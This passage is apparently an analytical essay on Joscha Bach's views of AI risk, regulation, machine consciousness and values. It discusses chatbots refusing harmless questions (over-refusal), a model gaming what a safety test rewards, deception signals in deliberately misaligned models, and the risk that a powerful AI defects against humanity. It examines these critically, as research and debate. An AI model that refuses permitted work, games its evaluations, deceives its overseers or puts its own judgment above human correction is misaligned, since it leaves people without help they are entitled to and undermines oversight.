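In the pessimistic case, with *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, delay is better, at 0.35 against 0.1, and it would remain better until *c* reached 80 percent. In the optimistic case, with *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.5, delay is worse, at 0.425 against 0.8. Delay improves the odds so little in this case that a *c* of 6 percent is enough to make it a mistake.

Bach and Trazzi disagree about all the inputs. Trazzi put *p* at 10 percent or less in his example of the microbe and the button, and he expects safety work to raise *q* well above *p*. Bach thinks *p* is high, although he gave no figure. His remarks about cars suggest that *q* is no higher than *p*, in which case delay is never the better choice. His fear of an AI winter suggests that *c* is large.

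A large *c* is hard to reconcile with Bach's belief that AGI is "almost inevitable". If somebody will build it regardless, *c* is close to zero, and delay is the better choice if it improves the odds at all. Bach could reply that AGI is inevitable only if nobody interrupts the work for long, but that would mean people can stop it.

Bach's argument about a last chance is much stronger against a delay of 30 or 40 years, which Trazzi thought younger people might accept, than against one of a few years, because the risk that civilization loses the ability to build AGI grows with time. If that risk is 1 percent a year, *c* is about 5 percent after five years, 30 percent after 35 and 50 percent after 69. Bach's argument also rests on his comparison of humanity to swarming locusts, for which he gave no dates.

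The formula leaves out people's lives during the delay. If AGI would kill everyone, a 30-year delay gives billions of people up to 30 more years, even if the eventual odds are no better. The formula also assigns zero value to a world that never builds AGI, the same as extinction. Bach would call such a world impoverished, but people would still be living in it. On the other hand, many people would die during the delay from diseases that a good AGI might have cured, and Bostrom's calculation emphasizes these deaths.

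### Cookie banners and laws that lapse

Bach told Trazzi that a lot of AI regulation could be beneficial, but that he didn't see how anyone could enact it under present conditions. As an example of a bad rule, he gave the cookie banner, which he called the most visible result of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. People click the banners away without reading them, and hackers still steal data. He thinks that regulators produce such rules to justify their work, and that they never answer for the results.

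The banners are a nuisance, but they don't come from the GDPR alone. An older EU directive already required consent for most cookies, and the GDPR set a stricter standard for consent. The banners were never a defence against hackers; separate GDPR rules require companies to secure personal data and report serious breaches.

Trazzi read out a listener's question that quoted Bach as saying European regulation would wreck 80 percent of AI research. As an example of such regulation, Bach cited a proposal that AI must not model emotions. He would like a tool that monitored his own mental states, and thinks psychologists could use one too. He wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI because, for example, whether the police should use face recognition depends on the context.

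The EU came closer to this than he expected. Even the draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 confined its ban on emotion recognition to policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Act may still burden developers, but it does not outlaw the tool Bach wanted.

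Trazzi asked what AI rule Bach would pass as president of the United States. Bach chose a rule about laws in general. Lawmakers would have to state what measurable improvement each new law should bring and by when, perhaps in six months or five years. If the improvement didn't arrive, the law would lapse. Anyone who had pushed it through despite knowing better might face consequences. If nobody can yet say how to measure a law's benefit, as with emotion recognition, he thinks it may be too early to legislate.

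This test would work well for cookie banners, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a law halved the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of five years without one would rise only from about 95 to 97.5 percent. Voters could therefore learn almost nothing from five quiet years about whether the law had worked. Lawmakers would have to measure something more frequent, such as dangerous incidents short of catastrophe.

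Recent American laws should at least produce such data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Neither law requires a licence to release a model, so both are far from Bach's "Internet FDA". They may still miss dangerous AI, since developers report incidents only after they happen.

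Amodei supports starting with transparency laws of this kind. He warns that overly prescriptive rules can become "safety theater", which is close to Bach's complaint about cookie banners. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that starting with transparency is too slow if, as Amodei believes, powerful AI is only a year or two away. Amodei acknowledges that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Bach treats the slowness and incompetence of governments as a reason to wait, but if Amodei is right about the timing, waiting for good evidence could mean having no binding rules when they are most needed.

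By 2026 Bach had a more definite proposal, which he described on Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *Digital Disruption*. He suggested that American states should have their own competing versions of the FDA, which could quickly approve drugs already allowed abroad. He accepted that this might cause more accidents. This kind of competition suits medicine much better than AGI, because most of a drug's risk falls on the patient who chooses it, while an AGI developer could pick the most permissive state and endanger people everywhere else too.

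### Green teams and pathogens

AI companies employ "red teams" to look for ways their systems could do harm. Bach thinks every company also needs a "green team" to work out what people lose when the company prevents something. He said that if a red team had examined the internet in advance, nobody would have allowed it, and there would have been no Amazon to help people through the pandemic. He also told Trazzi about a man whose dog was ill. Vets had no diagnosis, but ChatGPT suggested one. A vet found it plausible, and the dog survived. Bach complained that the chatbot had since begun to refuse such questions.

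Refusals have drawbacks, so a company that counts only the harm its system might do will refuse too often. But Bach was wrong that companies have no incentive to count the benefits, because they lose customers when a chatbot is useless. Trazzi also pointed out that OpenAI restricted its model for commercial benefit.

Trazzi asked what share of AI spending should go to safety, which he thought received 1 percent or less. Bach responded by asking how much Hollywood should spend on making films safe, and imagined an industry that spent half its budget making sure no film glorified violence. The comparison works for a chatbot that says something rude, but not for a system that might cause a pandemic, because the loss from a single failure could exceed all the benefits a green team had counted.

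Bach does accept some limits. He wants safety protocols for AI research like those in biotechnology. He thinks general language models should be "R-rated", open to adults as a library is, while a model in a school or bank should keep to its task and avoid harmful material. He likes open-source software because it keeps companies honest, but he does not want pathogens developed that way. He said he had no opinion yet on openly available AI as capable as a person.

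When Trazzi asked about AI-designed pathogens, Bach said he worried more about "hubristic people". He said the relevant papers were already public, and a chatbot's answers were worse than the papers "at the moment". In his view, the hard part was building a lab and learning to use it. Trazzi replied that this might change by 2025, and that GPT-4 could already suggest substitutes for materials a person could not buy.

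A randomized trial has since tested part of Bach's claim. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models beat experts on written biology tests, but that these tests don't capture hands-on skill. They gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks. This supports Bach's view that practical skill is the bottleneck, at least for beginners. The trial did not cover trained biologists, who already have that skill, or later, stronger models.

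Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and do not prove that anyone could build a weapon. Bach's remark that chatbots add nothing to the published papers was about the models of 2023, so it would be unwise to rely on it now.

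### Fear of AI in 2026

Bach told Vance Crowe in May 2026 that people should not be afraid of AI, partly because he expected it to create jobs. According to The Vance Crowe Podcast's summary, he also called AI the most equitable technology ever built, because $20 a month gives anyone access to "a thousand Einsteins". He said on *Digital Disruption* in June that he had expected the first powerful systems to be so expensive that companies would keep the best for themselves, but that instead almost anyone could use something close to what industry used, and academics could work with openly available models. "AI is a lot safer and more equitable than I thought it would be," he said. He compared the models to extremely smart interns and thought they were improving predictably enough for people to react.

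Bach blamed campaigners as well as the press for making people afraid. In 2023 he told Trazzi that most people now thought AI should not happen at all. Later polling suggests that the public is more moderate. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes a survey of 6,799 likely voters in contested American districts and states, who strongly preferred guardrails to either a ban or no regulation. Transformer advises some caution because an advocacy group ran the poll.

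Bach summarized the argument for extinction as saying that humans have taken the habitats of the other large apes, and a smarter successor competing for space and resources would do the same to us. He said this seems sensible to a very logical person, but that gut feeling, or an understanding of complex systems, suggests the story is "way, way more complicated". It probably is, but a complicated situation can also turn out worse than anyone expected, so Bach would need to say which complication protects us.

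His other evidence was about the systems then in use, and he admitted that the future was hard to predict. Less than two months after the interview came out, Anthropic reported the incidents that led it to pause training. Those incidents make it harder to argue that later systems will be safe because present ones behave well, though they don't show that AI will exterminate anyone.

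## Conscious machines and the values they might discover

Bach's alternative to golems is a conscious machine that understands the conditions under which it and others exist and works out for itself that it should cooperate. In the interview, he called the search for AI "capable of having shared purposes with us" the most important safety research in the world.

### Obedience and its limits

Trazzi compared research on deception in language models to making vaccines, because a model that lies on request can help researchers catch others that lie. Bach answered that people lie either to get ahead of somebody or to escape punishment, and that developers were giving AI the second motive. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what the system does, and the system comes to favour whatever scores well. It learns which answers score badly without learning why they are wrong. Bach suspected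 that the people who train models this way had grown up like that.

Bach's upbringing in East Germany probably influenced this view. On Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he described the country as a state that tried to motivate workers with moral slogans, while people privately looked after their own interests and little got done in the big factories. He told Trazzi that a world in which people behave well only for a reward, or out of fear, is not the best possible one.

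There is some evidence for his complaint. OpenAI describes how a model can recognize that it is in a safety test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. Such a model is trying to work out what earns points. But the example also counts against Bach's remedy, which is AI that understands its situation. A better understanding would have corrected the model's mistake about the reward without giving it any reason to care about the danger, so it could have refused just to pass the test.

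Developers have also begun to give models reasons for the behavior they want. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles it had used to train Claude with a long document explaining why it wants the model to behave as it does. Bach could fairly object that training still rewards the model for agreeing with the explanation.

Trazzi pointed out that training always needs some pressure, and asked how to raise a child to do good. Bach is a vegetarian, but he would not punish his children for eating meat. He only wants them to know what the choice implies. There are things he would punish, however. He said his family is non-violent because the parents hold a monopoly on violence, which they have used once. So even Bach's children choose their values under the protection of somebody stronger. Parents can relax this control because a child's judgement usually grows along with its strength,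 but nobody knows whether an AI's judgement will do the same.

### Starting with a cat

A listener asked how anyone could prove, without risking people's lives, that an AGI would love them. Bach suggested that researchers could begin with something small, such as a catlike AI under safety protocols, because a cat makes its own decisions and still gets on with people. He thought it unwise to "wake up the internet" and hope for the best.

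This is the most practical part of his proposal, and it is cautious. But Bach had said earlier that a good AGI should cooperate because that is right, not as part of a transaction, and by his own account a cat cooperates because it would otherwise have to find its own food. An artificial cat that relied on its makers for electricity would mainly show that dependence leads to cooperation, and a superhuman AI may not depend on anyone.

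Trazzi had a lower standard in mind, his careful coffee-fetching robot, and asked whether building it would be a good outcome. Bach started talking about the political compass and never answered. The robot needs only a fair grasp of what its owner would object to, not consciousness or a theory of the good, so it would be easier to build and test. But it would also serve a bad owner, and if it understood perfectly that the owner wanted the coffee poisoned, it might poison it.

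Bach's hope for machines with moral judgement of their own addresses that case, but a machine able to refuse a poisoner can also refuse anyone else. People would need to be very sure of its judgement before they gave up the power to overrule it.

### Telling consciousness from an imitation

The Google chatbot that convinced Blake Lemoine that it was sentient talked about perceiving its surroundings while it meditated. Bach pointed out that it had no way to sit and was stringing together words that sounded as though it knew what sitting and thinking are like. He agreed that Lemoine was right "from an artistic perspective", but attributed the mistake to a strong need for meaning.

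Bach can't dismiss the chatbot merely because it was simulating, since he believes that people do the same. More recently, he told Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews* that only a simulation can be conscious. In his account, the brain's cells exchange signals and together produce a model of what it would be like if a single observer existed. He regards such a pattern as real to the extent that something implements it, as computers and people implement money, so that it has effects and keeps itself going. The chatbot's meditation fails this test because the chatbot produced sentences about an inner process that wasn't running.

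That is convincing about meditation but harder to apply to everything a language model says about itself. Bach admitted to Hsu in 2024 that telling fake experience from real experience was "super hairy" and that he had no good handle on it. This is a serious gap in a safety plan that relies on consciousness, because a golem that has learned from human writing can say all the right things about love and shared purpose.

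Bach's institute is trying to close the gap. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* summarizes the institute's Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, which holds that general-purpose computers with enough resources can implement consciousness. They would do so through second-order perception that organizes itself and makes the whole system more coherent. Second-order perception means perceiving that one is perceiving, and coherence means that the many partial models in a mind fit together. Bach compares the process that achieves this coherence to the way computers on a blockchain agree on who owns which coin. In *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee list another principle from the institute, "genesis", which holds that consciousness comes early, as a way of learning, and that complex intelligence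 depends on it.

Genesis seems to conflict with something else Bach told Rutt. Rutt suggested that intelligence and consciousness are "relatively orthogonal", meaning that a system can have much of one and little of the other. His example was a Waymo self-driving car, which handles traffic very well without being conscious. Bach agreed, though he noted that the car does not keep learning while it drives. He thinks a bacterium is probably not conscious and a cat almost certainly is, because a cat's behaviour would be so hard to hardwire.

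The two views are consistent if brains, which have to organize themselves, become coherent through consciousness, while engineers can make a car coherent by training it. But then AI can become far more capable without becoming conscious. Somebody would have to build conscious AI on purpose, and before that happens, engineers might train the most powerful systems without consciousness.

CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* proposes building and analysing candidate systems rather than relying on behaviour alone. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, reports that Bach rejects any Turing test for consciousness on the grounds that consciousness depends on internal organization and a performance can't establish it. Fitz, a researcher at the institute, plans to start with a cellular automaton, a simple artificial world whose cells change according to fixed rules. He would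 add a network of small neural models on top, each predicting part of this world and sending the others imperfect messages. He expects the exchange to produce a shared model that includes the network itself.

Fitz proposes to measure how much the parts of such a system depend on one another's information, and what proportion of its predictions are about other predictions. He would also measure how long its internal states last and how strongly changes in its representations affect what it does next. High scores would show that a machine has the organization the theory requires, but unless the theory is correct, they would not show that it feels anything. The measurements also don't cover how the machine would treat people.

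In 2026 Anthropic researchers found some organization of this general kind in a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, though nobody had designed it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They hold that a person is conscious of something when the brain makes it available to all its specialized parts at once, in a "global workspace". The Anthropic team looked for internal states that Claude was ready to put into words. They found a small set, which they named J-space, that the rest of the network also used for flexible reasoning.

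In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish, an automatic skill that continued without the workspace, much as a person's automatic skills do.

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but advise caution. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little of the self-sustaining activity found in a brain. Safron and colleagues argue that a system could have a working global workspace without experiencing anything. In 2025, Bach still held that language models only simulate experience, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*.

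J-space is therefore weak evidence that Claude is conscious, but good evidence that researchers can look inside a system, as Bach recommends, instead of relying on its own reports. It also counts somewhat against his hope that consciousness will lead to cooperation, because J-space contained signs of deception and malicious intent in models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. A workspace can be used for bad plans as well as good ones, and the best use of this discovery so far may be the lie detection that Trazzi had in mind.

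### The longest game

Bach thinks that a conscious machine, if one were built, should act so that agency continues for as long as possible, which he calls playing the longest game. He calls the best possible player of this game "God", crediting Thomas Aquinas with the idea, and says that AI should align with God rather than with people.

Bach describes a self as a model of an agent that runs on one brain, and a god as a model of an agent that runs on several, with nothing supernatural involved. His example is the Dalai Lama. When one holder of the office dies, advisers choose another person and teach him who he is, partly from his predecessors' journals, so the same agent continues in a new body. Families also become agents of this kind when their members ask what the family needs from them. Bach told Rutt that "God" is the best agent people could form together if they extended this from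 families to companies, nations and finally the whole of civilization.

This definition gives very little practical guidance. When Trazzi asked what the game would look like in ten years, Bach had no idea. Day to day, he said, he mostly tries to survive until his children are out of the house, and to be good to his family and friends. But he did use the prisoner's dilemma to argue for cooperating.

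Bach used no numbers, but a standard set of scores for the prisoner's dilemma makes his argument easier to check. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each.

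Now let them play again and again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and after that defects for ever. Let *δ* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while defecting now brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation holds when

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The players can keep cooperating as long as the next round matters at least half as much as this one.

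Trazzi objected that people die, so the game is finite. If Bach were in his last months, Trazzi might gain by defecting, though he said he wouldn't do it. In theory, knowing which round is the last undermines cooperation from the start. Players will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the first round. Bach could have answered that people rarely know which round is the last. If a player values every round equally and there is always the same chance of another, *δ* is that chance, and 50 percent is enough to sustain cooperation.

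His actual answer was about purpose. He returned to *Barbie*, whose heroine has everything but is terrified of death because her possessions lead nowhere. Pleasure, he said, is the brain's way of getting us to do things that ultimately serve to carry agency into the future, for instance by having children. Somebody who wins by being mean and leaves nothing behind is like a tapeworm without offspring. A player who came to share this view would have a longer future to think about, but one who didn't care about the future would still have no reason to cooperate in the last round.

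Bach also said that you should basically never defect in an infinite game, which is too strong. If the other player is going to defect forever, cooperating brings 0 a round instead of 1, so permanent defection by both players is stable too. A long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the kind of war Bach fears, each of two AIs could do best by fighting for as long as the other does.

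Unequal power causes a bigger problem. Suppose that a player who breaks off cooperation gets *p* points in each later round, instead of the 1 assumed above. The condition for cooperation becomes *δ* ≥ 2/(5 − *p*). At *p* = 2 the next round must count for two-thirds as much as this one, and once *p* reaches 3 no weight below one is enough. An AI that could take what it wanted from humanity after a break would be in that position, so it might plan for the distant future and still have no reason to cooperate with us.

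Bach is a vegetarian because he doesn't want cows to suffer needlessly, even though they cannot retaliate and don't care whether he suffers. He made this choice at 14 and says he has no rational argument that would oblige others to make it. He would eat cows if he needed them to survive. People living beside a much stronger AI would need at least as much consideration from it as Bach shows cows, and the repeated game does not explain why he cares about cows' suffering.

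### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals tend to move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Bach agrees that murder is not good just because people commit it. But he thinks Leahy drew the wrong conclusion from Hume's point by treating preferences as a fixed starting point. In Bach's account of this view, Leahy has his preferences, other people have theirs, and they can only fight or negotiate. Bach compared this to justifying theft by saying that one likes chocolate.

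Trazzi answered that people will still agree on some basic things, such as not wanting to be in pain. Bach replied that some people enjoy pain, and that people can change what they want. A child doesn't want to go to the dentist, and the parent may not want to go either, but the parent has to learn to want it because the child's health requires it. Bach argued that every "ought" has to come from an "is", meaning what is possible and what our choices will lead to.

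Bach is right that preferences are open to criticism, since facts can show people that one thing they want will ruin another. But the dentist example works because the parent already wants the child to be healthy. Without that wish, knowing that dentists prevent toothache would give the parent no reason to take the child to one. When Trazzi asked where the parent's duty comes from, Bach said that children carry the family into the future. His argument therefore depends on assuming that families, or agency in general, ought to continue. Leahy likewise assumes that his mother ought to live, which is easier to accept.

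Bach might appeal to evolution here. Agents that don't care about continuing tend to disappear, so the values that last will be the ones that favour lasting. This is a reasonable prediction, but it doesn't make the surviving values good. Bach himself gave the counterexample of Genghis Khan, who killed so many people that the loss is visible in population figures, and whose descendants, he said, still govern in many places. He called this history horrible, but his reasons for not living like a barbarian warrior were that the opportunities are poor these days and that such values don't allow a very long game. If conquest became a good long-term strategy again, someone who judged values by the longest game would have no reason to condemn it.

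### Whether free minds would agree

Bach expects that fully liberated minds would all become the same entity. If machines that shed their delusions also converged on one view, their makers could build a mind that thinks clearly and let it discover the right values, instead of having to write them down.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is an objection to the idea that intelligence would lead machines to discover good values. It holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Intelligence helps an agent predict what its actions will cause, but a prediction doesn't settle which result to prefer. A doctor and a poisoner can agree about everything in toxicology and still want different outcomes. The objection also applies to a machine that can rewrite itself. If its goal is to make paper clips, it will judge any change to that goal by how many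 paper clips would result, and so will keep the goal.

The best support for Bach is what he called the universality hypothesis on Manifold: any sufficiently general learner, with enough data and computing power, will arrive at a model with an equivalent structure. Researchers found that image-recognition networks with different designs learn many of the same features, and a team at MIT found similarities between such networks and the visual cortex. A mind that keeps removing contradictions from its models might eventually examine its goals too, notice that one of them was an accident of its training, and drop it, as people sometimes do with prejudices.

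But networks that agree about the edges and curves in a picture agree about facts, as the doctor and the poisoner do. People usually give up a prejudice because it conflicts with something else they care about, such as fairness. Carlsmith's two kinds of utilitarian could each remove every contradiction from their views and still want opposite futures.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Training on human writing may make humane goals much more common than goals like making paper clips. The thesis is a reason not to count on intelligence to make AI kind, but it doesn't prove that AI will be hostile.

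Bach doesn't quite count on it either. He said that a liberated mind able to love people "might decide to keep us around", and he conceded that AI will not make the right decisions by default. If clear thinking led reliably to good values, a bad start would matter much less, because any sufficiently capable AI would correct itself. Golems may still do a lot of damage before anything wiser exists, so somebody has to work out how to build the right kind of AI in time. This is close to what Leahy had told him in June.
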